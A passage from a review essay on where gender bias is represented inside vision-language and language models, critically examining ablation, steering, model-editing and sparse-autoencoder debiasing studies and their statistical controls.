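No occupation had a male score and a mostly female answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues take this as evidence that the late layers filter out only female associations. But only two of the 15 occupations had a mostly female answer, so this mismatch had little chance to appear.

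The profiles also fit a simpler description, in which the late layers shift all pictures towards the male words. Suppose that florists score 0.3 and firefighters −0.3 in the middle layers. A filter that removed only the female signal would change these scores to 0 and −0.3, while a shift of −0.3 for every picture would change them to 0 and −0.6. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that the male scores usually become stronger, which fits the shift better. The shift might be a male default that the model adds to its image tokens, or a result of the choice of word vectors. Scoring pictures without people at the same late layers would help to distinguish these explanations.

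In the base version of Qwen2-VL, before instruction tuning, the female scores also peaked in the middle and then declined, though less steeply. The decline therefore probably comes from pretraining, and later training may make it steeper. This comparison covers only the image tokens, so it does not show whether the base model also gives mostly male answers.

When the researchers entered occupation names without a picture, the female score for "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" rose in the late layers instead of declining. They conclude that the decline is specific to pictures and that the associations originate in the image encoder.

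The second conclusion goes too far, because all the scores were computed inside the language model. Text tokens and image tokens also have different functions. At the end of a text prompt, the late layers have to produce the next word, which could be "she", and this can strengthen a gender signal there. The model produces no words at its image tokens, so the same explanation doesn't apply to them.

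### Removing and adding a gender direction

To test whether the signal affects the answers, Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from all the image tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. They used the direction they had derived from female and male words, and tested 20 pictures for each of seven occupations. The table shows the number of "female" answers for the four occupations where they report a drop.

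| Occupation | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Preschool teacher | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Librarian | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Pilot | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The fall for nurses, from 65 to 30 per cent, is the largest. If seven answers changed from "female" to "male" and none changed the other way, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. If the removal changed as many answers as possible in both directions, 13 to "male" and 6 to "female", the probability is about 0.17. The other three changes are too small to interpret separately, although all four are in the predicted direction.

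A larger problem is that the researchers did not test a random direction for comparison. If any damage to the image tokens makes Qwen2-VL answer "male" by default, the number of "female" answers will drop for every occupation where it was above zero. It also dropped for pilots, which the researchers do not list among the occupations with a female-leaning score. For firefighters, it was already zero and stayed there.

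The steering experiment did include a control with random vectors. The researchers derived a direction from pictures of visibly female and male people and added it to the models' activations for pictures from three divergent occupations, 30 for each. At the middle layers of Qwen2-VL, the share of "female" answers rose from about 22 to 100 per cent as they increased the steering strength. In LLaVA-v1.6, it reached about 97 per cent before the output began to deteriorate. Random vectors of the same size changed the share by only a few points.

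This is convincing evidence that both models can respond to gender information at the image tokens. It is weaker evidence that the models use this information for ambiguous pictures, because the added direction came from pictures of people whose gender was obvious. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that the random vectors also rule out damage as the explanation for the removal result, but they only added random vectors and did not test removing them. The two experiments also used different directions, so the best next step would be to repeat the removal with the direction from pictures and with random directions of matched size.

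### Suppressed, or already moved?

Even if the female signal in the image tokens declines in the late layers, the decline may not affect the answer. Earlier experiments suggest that information from the picture reaches the words of the question, and then the last token, well before the end of the network, so the answer may no longer depend on the image tokens by then.

LLaVA's answers about hairdressers support this explanation. Depending on the question, LLaVA either describes more hairdressers as women than as men or calls nearly all of them male. If the picture comes before the question, the question cannot affect the image tokens, so any late decline in those tokens' female score is the same in both cases. The decline therefore cannot explain the difference between the answers, which must arise at the text tokens.

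The steering experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding the female direction to the image tokens in the late layers did not change the answers. If those layers had suppressed a signal that the answers still needed, restoring it should have changed them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues caution that activations are several times larger in the late layers, so the same addition is proportionally smaller there. Scaling the addition to each layer's activation size would remove this doubt.

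Attention knockout in other models also shows that text tokens can hold the image information needed for an answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) stopped the last token in Qwen3-VL-4B from attending directly to the image at any layer, and accuracy barely changed. Disrupting the route through the text reduced accuracy sharply. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that a VLM could still partly describe a picture when the words it was generating could not attend directly to the image, but failed completely when the words of the prompt could not.

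These results show which route information takes in general, but not when gender information takes it. The table lists three experiments that would help decide between the two explanations, using a picture of a florist as the example. "Suppressed" means that the answer still depends on the image tokens in the late layers.

| Experiment | If the signal is suppressed | If it has already moved |
|---|---|---|
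| Keep the image tokens at their layer-16 values in all later layers | More "female" answers | No change |
| Stop the text tokens from drawing on the image after layer 16 | The answers change | No change |
| Measure gender at the question's tokens and the last token, layer by layer | No female signal builds up there before the decline | A female signal builds up there before the decline |

The first experiment is the most direct because it undoes the supposed suppression and leaves everything up to layer 16 unchanged. Song and colleagues froze tokens in this way in their study of coloured shapes. The second experiment could use the method from *What's in the Image?*, which blocks attention from a chosen layer onwards. *From Vision to Language* (2026) applied the same block to Qwen2.5-VL, one of the four models in the gender study, but at every layer at once. This tests whether a route is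 necessary but doesn't show at which layers the model uses it.

If the signal has already moved, the model may be answering "male" because the question's wording favours it or because a component adds a male default at the last token. Researchers could look for such a component by copying the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks at that token between the florist's run and a run on a makeup artist.

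The activations at the image tokens could matter even if they do not affect the answer, because image search and ranking systems reuse such activations. In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues checked which clearly gendered pictures were closest to their ambiguous ones. For florists and preschool teachers, 70 to 80 per cent of the closest pictures showed women. However, the reference pictures mostly showed women indoors in service jobs and men outdoors in physical ones, so the matches may reflect the setting.

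### Unequal probabilities behind an "equal" answer

Lan and colleagues asked models which gender would do a job better and found a gap that is visible without any internal measurement. They counted neutral answers such as "equal" as fair. On the gender questions in one data set, LLaVA-NeXT-13B gave fair answers 77 per cent of the time, and the older LLaVA-1.5-13B did so 55 per cent of the time. Four of the eight options in their example are neutral, so random choices would score about 50 per cent.

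They then looked only at the probabilities of the male and female options, rescaled to add up to one, and measured how far these were from an even split. With p as the share of one gender, the measure is

KL = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A split of about 81 to 19 between the genders on every question would give LLaVA-NeXT-13B's average of 0.201. A model can thus answer "equal" while one gender is about four times as likely as the other, though this ratio means little when "equal" has almost all the probability. The average also does not show which gender is more likely, and this may change with the job or the person in the reference picture.

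When Lan and colleagues read answers from the late layers, the share of fair answers fell suddenly in the last one. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe this as the closest result to theirs, but it is not a replication, because it concerns the choice of a neutral word rather than a female signal in the image tokens. Lan and colleagues also found the drop both with and without pictures, whereas the female score declined only with pictures.

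Their finding that parts of a layer carry conflicting information about fairness has a similar limit. They took the vector entering a layer and the vector after attention, passed each through the final layer, and labelled it fair or biased based on the resulting answer. The second vector includes the first, so different labels show that attention changed this early answer, not that the layer holds two separate stores of social knowledge.

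### Fine-tuning that changes the answers

The best controlled comparison of encoded and expressed bias uses text alone. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, gave three language models prompts such as "My friend is a nurse" and used the same prompts for both measurements. For expressed bias, they generated 60 continuations per occupation and computed

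bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

An occupation with 57 male and 3 female continuations scores −0.90. To assess encoded bias, the study measured how far the last token's activation lay along a gender direction and how widely these values varied between occupations. It compared this spread with the spread along 200 random directions, and used topics such as diseases and months as controls.

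Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on over 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17. The spread along the gender direction also shrank but stayed above the random range, so their paper's title somewhat overstates the contrast. The occupations' order along that direction still matched the bias the model had expressed before fine-tuning.

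Removing the direction at every layer and token of the original model lowered the overall measure of expressed bias for occupations from 0.44 to 0.08. The direction therefore affects the gender of the continuations. But neutral continuations also lower the measure, so the removal may have stopped the model from writing about gender at all. Testing whether the model can still write "she" after "My mother is a nurse" would help show whether the removal weakened only the stereotype or the model's ability to express gender in general.

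An instruction to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, "reflecting common gender roles of the time", brought the bias back. Bouchouchi and colleagues interpret this as reactivating a suppressed bias, but a model that has learned how people wrote in the 1950s could follow the instruction without associating electricians with men in its ordinary answers. Bedtime stories provide better evidence of a remaining bias, because the prompt doesn't ask for stereotypes. Fine-tuning lowered expressed bias from 0.28 to 0.08 in reading exercises for learners of English but did not reduce it in the stories.

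*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks in commercial models' answers. Safety-aligned models stereotyped less on tasks that looked like bias tests than on tasks that did not, but Grok-4.1, which seldom refused, stereotyped consistently on all the tasks. The study did not measure activations, so it cannot show what the models encode.

Further training does not always separate what a model encodes from what it writes. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared BERT, the base version of LLaMA-2-7b and its chat version on seven categories of stereotypes about women. The encoded and expressed stereotypes matched most closely in the chat version, with a correlation of 0.55. General instruction tuning may have different effects from fine-tuning aimed at gender bias. To find out which pattern applies to pictures, researchers would need to measure both encoded and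 expressed stereotypes in the base and chat versions of a VLM.

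## Does knowing the location tell us where to change the model?

Researchers often try to locate a concept so they can change how the model handles it. Meng and colleagues averaged causal traces of GPT models over many facts, and the results pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers. Their editing method, ROME, therefore rewrites the second weight matrix of one such block. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that this was the right place.

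### Facts that can be edited almost anywhere

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact, they traced how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored five neighbouring feed-forward blocks. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and scored the edit by

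score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at layers where its tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent.

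Tracing had little room to help here, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes from failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, and with editing methods for which the choice of layer explained less.

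They also tried tasks that should depend more on where the original fact is stored, such as erasing it or making the model more confident of it. Across all tasks and methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance in edit success. It explained the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

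Their explanation is that every layer adds to the same running total, the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. Many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. Tracing shows which activations carry the fact in an ordinary run, but editing requires knowing where a change would have the desired effect. Basu and colleagues' edits to LLaVA fit this account, since editing middle and later layers also partly worked.

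Tracing was still useful for other choices, such as which token to target. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The experiments covered short factual sentences in two language models, so they don't show that the layer is equally unimportant for an association between nurses and women.

### Six layers of LLaVA

Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison for gender in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They chose three language layers and three image-encoder layers whose indirect effects they had already measured. In each layer, they multiplied two of the feed-forward block's weight matrices by 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 and measured the change in a bias score on 1,000 FACET pictures. The unmodified model's score was 0.326.

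| Layer | Indirect effect | Change at 0.9 (mildest) | Change at 0.7 | Change at 0.5 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 0 | −0.0384 | +0.052 | +0.043 | +0.049 |
| Language 16 | −0.0685 | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Language 31 | −0.0755 | +0.189 | +0.182 | +0.153 |
| Image 0 | −0.0390 | +0.194 | +0.183 | +0.176 |
| Image 15 | −0.0404 | +0.161 | +0.160 | +0.158 |
| Image 23 | −0.0400 | +0.161 | +0.161 | +0.161 |

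They report a correlation of 0.33 at a strength of 0.7 and conclude that a large indirect effect does not identify a good place to intervene. Six layers are far too few to support a conclusion either way. The usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation r from n points is

tanh(atanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

which here runs from −0.66 to 0.90. Detecting a true correlation of 0.33 with 80 per cent probability would take about 70 layers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has only 56. Analysing individual pictures, as Hase and colleagues did with individual facts, would be more informative.

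The published figures don't reproduce the 0.33 either. The correlation is 0.18 if the indirect effects keep their minus signs, and −0.18 if we use only the sizes of the effects, which are what matter for this question.

The bottom row points to a more basic problem. LLaVA-1.5 skips the image encoder's last layer, layer 23, so scaling that layer's weights should not change the score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the edit may not be reaching this layer, but then the score should have stayed at 0.326. A constant scoring offset, which could also explain their encoder effects, would change the score by 0.161 at every strength.

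If the other two image layers have the same offset, their real changes at a strength of 0.7 are only +0.022 and −0.001. An offset in all six layers would not change the correlation between the size of the indirect effect and the change in bias, but if only the image layers have it, the correlation rises from −0.18 to 0.65. That could be evidence that location does help, although the interval would still include zero.

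Two other features of the results make an offset or another error more likely. In four of the six layers, the mildest edit produced the largest change. Only language layer 16, which Zhao and colleagues describe as essentially unresponsive, shows a change that starts near zero and grows with the strength of the edit. The indirect effects for the image layers are also suspect because they should be zero.

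A positive change may not be an improvement. By the paper's formula, the score is the average probability of "yes" when the question contains the wrong gender word. A rise would mean that LLaVA more often accepts "male nurse" for an image of a woman, yet Zhao and colleagues count it as a reduction in bias. They also worry that damage to the image encoder makes the model answer "no" by default and inflates the score, but under this formula more "no" answers would lower it.

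### Steering before the decision is visible

Better evidence about VLMs comes from pictures in which an object has an unusual colour. A VLM shown a blue banana may answer "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens at the last token to find the layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow" and stays ahead. They then steered three models at five layers, from early in the network up to this crossover, to try to make them follow the picture more often.

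They computed the direction from 200 examples, as the average activation for pictures with altered colours minus the average for the normal versions, and added it at every token. In InternVL2, steering at layer 3 raised accuracy on 293 other pictures by 3.4 percentage points. The gain was 2.4 points at layers 6 and 13, zero at layer 19 and 0.3 points at layer 26, which they treat as the crossover. (Elsewhere in the paper, the average crossover for this model is at layer 21.2, but steering did almost nothing on either side of that.)

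This pattern makes sense if the last token has already received most of the image information it uses by the time the decision becomes detectable. Marin-Llobet and colleagues likewise found that adding a female direction to the image tokens in late layers did not change the answers.

The gains are small, though. The 3.4-point gain in InternVL2 comes from 16 answers that improved and 6 that got worse. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time. That calculation doesn't account for Nooralahzadeh and colleagues picking the best of five layers using the same pictures. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2-VL, where 11 answers improved and one got worse at layer 6. In LLaVA-1.5, the best layer for this method was 12, just before the average crossover at 13.5, so "early" doesn't describe all three models. Steering with random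 directions of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on the direction.

### The same intervention in five models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) kept the intervention the same and varied the model. They gave language models text-only mathematics problems and studied sign errors, in which the model writes a minus where a plus belongs, or the reverse, but does the rest of the calculation correctly. They tested five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts, for a total of ten combinations of model and task.

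For each error, the researchers used the logit lens to find the layer at which the written sign had its largest lead over the other sign. In every combination, this layer was in the last quarter of the network for at least 70 per cent of the errors. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at a few late layers that contributed most to the sign. This changed the sign in 4 to 93 per cent of new cases where the model had written a minus. The highest figure, for Llama-3.3-70B on integration, is 13 of 14 cases, so the true rate could be below 70 per cent. Random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs.

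Phi-4 was the most resistant model, with success rates of about 4 per cent on both tasks, although 97 to 100 per cent of its errors peaked in the last quarter of its layers. Agarwal and colleagues predicted this failure before testing the new cases. Phi-4 writes the sign in about 15 late layers. On determinants, the wrong sign typically led by 17.8 logits, and averaging out the 15 layers that contributed most reduced that lead by only 1.34.

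Whether Phi-4 is well localized depends on the definition. Its decision appears late, but many layers contribute to it. A researcher who defined location by the number of layers needed to remove the effect would have called Phi-4 poorly localized and might have expected steering to fail. The results therefore give more reason to doubt the depth at which a decision appears as a guide to steering than to doubt measurements of how many components contribute.

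The successes also show a problem with using a direction to correct errors. In Llama, subtracting the minus direction changed the sign in 131 of 138 determinants where minus had been correct. It changed none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction represents "minus" whether or not minus is correct. A gender direction could behave the same way, so steering towards "he" to correct the pronoun for male nurses may also make the model write "he" for women.

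### Switching off features for social groups

Two methods based on sparse autoencoders have had more success at reducing social bias. DeBiasLens, the method introduced in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trains an autoencoder on the output of a model's image or text encoder, without using labels for gender, age or race. It then uses labelled examples to find entries that are active for nearly everyone in one group but not for the other groups, and sets the most active of these entries to zero. Finally, it blends the autoencoder's reconstruction v̂ with the original vector v:

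v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v

With α = 0.6, the method lowered the gender skew of CLIP's search results for occupations from 33.5 to 21.5 when applied to the image encoder, and to 16.2 when applied to the text encoder. The skew is the MaxSkew measure that Madasu and colleagues used, multiplied by 100. Bend-VLM, a competing method that doesn't search for internal features, reached a skew of 10.2.

The paper also compares the selected entries with random ones in CLIP's image encoder. The table shows the skew at α = 0.6.

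| Type of skew | Random entries off | Gender entries off | Age entries off | Race entries off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Age | 95.8 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 94.9 |
| Race | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 55.8 |

The choice of entries clearly matters for age and race but hardly matters for gender. In a related test, the skew fell from 18.8 for the original image vectors to 14.2 after the full procedure, and switching off random entries instead gave about the same result. Most of the reduction in gender skew therefore seems to come from blending in the reconstruction.

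The reconstruction loses a lot of information. When it replaced the original vector entirely (α = 1), CLIP's accuracy at recognising ten kinds of object fell from 99.5 to 59.1 per cent. At α = 0.6, accuracy was 97.5 per cent. Losing information may reduce skew just by making the search results more random. This would not explain the results for the age and race entries, because those entries were compared with random ones after the same blending.

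DeBiasLens can reduce bias in generative VLMs with little loss of general performance. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of prompts on which the model answered "yes" at significantly different rates for men and women fell from 0.62 to 0.50 at α = 0.6. Its score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, rose slightly, from 1,440 to 1,454. At α = 1, the share fell to 0.41, but the MME score dropped to 1,152. Repeating the random-entry comparison in LLaVA would show whether the gender entries matter more there than in CLIP.

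DiffLens applies a similar idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained an autoencoder on one layer in the middle of the network. They used gradients to estimate how much each entry affects the probability that a classifier assigns to "male" or "female", then strengthened or weakened the entries with the largest effects rather than the most active ones.

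Bias here is the distance between the generated mix of people and an equal mix. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, this is √2 · |p − 0.5|. Across four occupations, Stable Diffusion's average distance for gender fell from 0.564, equivalent to a split of about 90 to 10, to 0.046, or about 53 to 47. For age it fell from 0.752 to 0.049. For race it fell much less, from 0.558 to 0.401, while fine-tuning the model reached 0.198. A standard measure of image quality did not get worse for any of the three attributes.

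The most informative test used P2, a face generator, and changed only how the researchers chose what to edit, keeping the layer fixed. Similarity compares each image before and after the edit, and higher values mean more of the image stayed the same.

| What they edited in P2 | Distance from gender balance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | – |
| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 0.806 |
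| Most active autoencoder entries | 0.303 | 0.939 |
| Neurons with the largest estimated effect | 0.072 | 0.860 |
| Autoencoder entries with the largest estimated effect | 0.002 | 0.948 |

Editing the most active entries made the imbalance worse, while editing those with the largest estimated effects almost removed it. This difference shows that the choice of entries matters, though a row for random entries would make the comparison stronger. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar advantage for features chosen partly by their effect on the output.

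In DiffLens, Shi and colleagues can adjust the strength of the edit to produce almost any gender mix, including nearly all men. A balanced result therefore shows that the chosen entries control apparent gender, but not that they cause the original bias. Some of the entries also control short hair, moustaches or a sideways pose. The researchers chose the layer in advance, following earlier work, so the experiment doesn't show which layer would be best.

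### Choosing and testing an edit

Knowing a concept's location is most useful for ruling out places to edit. An edit to LLaVA-1.5's last encoder layer cannot work, and steering the image tokens is unlikely to work once the relevant information has passed to the text tokens. Tests that measure effects on the output can then narrow the choice of features within a layer. If several components do the same job, the researcher also has to know how many there are, because editing only one may change nothing.

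Researchers have to compare the remaining candidates by editing them. Suppose a researcher wants LLaVA to stop assuming that a nurse whose face is hidden is a woman. Activation replacement points to layer 16, but the researcher also tries editing layer 8. This table gives invented percentages of answers that use "she".

| Person in the picture | No edit | Edit at layer 16 | Edit at layer 8 | Random edit at layer 16 |
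|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, face hidden | 80 | 50 | 55 | 78 |
| Nurse, visibly a woman | 98 | 65 | 96 | 97 |
| Nurse, visibly a man | 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Mechanic, face hidden | 10 | 3 | 12 | 10 |

The edit at layer 8 weakens the association between nurses and women and leaves most of the correct answers unchanged. The edit at layer 16 does better on the top row, but it also makes the model write "he" for a third of the women visible in the images, and it strengthens the association between mechanics and men. It pushes the model towards "he" in general, much like the subtraction of "minus" in Llama.

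The random edit shows that the change at layer 16 isn't just the result of disturbing the model. Another easy control is to run the editing code at zero strength. If the score still changes, as it probably would have in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the code itself is causing the change. The researcher should also choose the layer and strength on one set of pictures and report results on another, because testing the best of many edits on the pictures used to choose it overstates its effect.

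A change to the model also needs to be tested on other occupations. In CLIP, ablating the gender heads made the model better at recognising female doctors but worse at recognising nurses, and testing on doctors alone would not have shown the decline.
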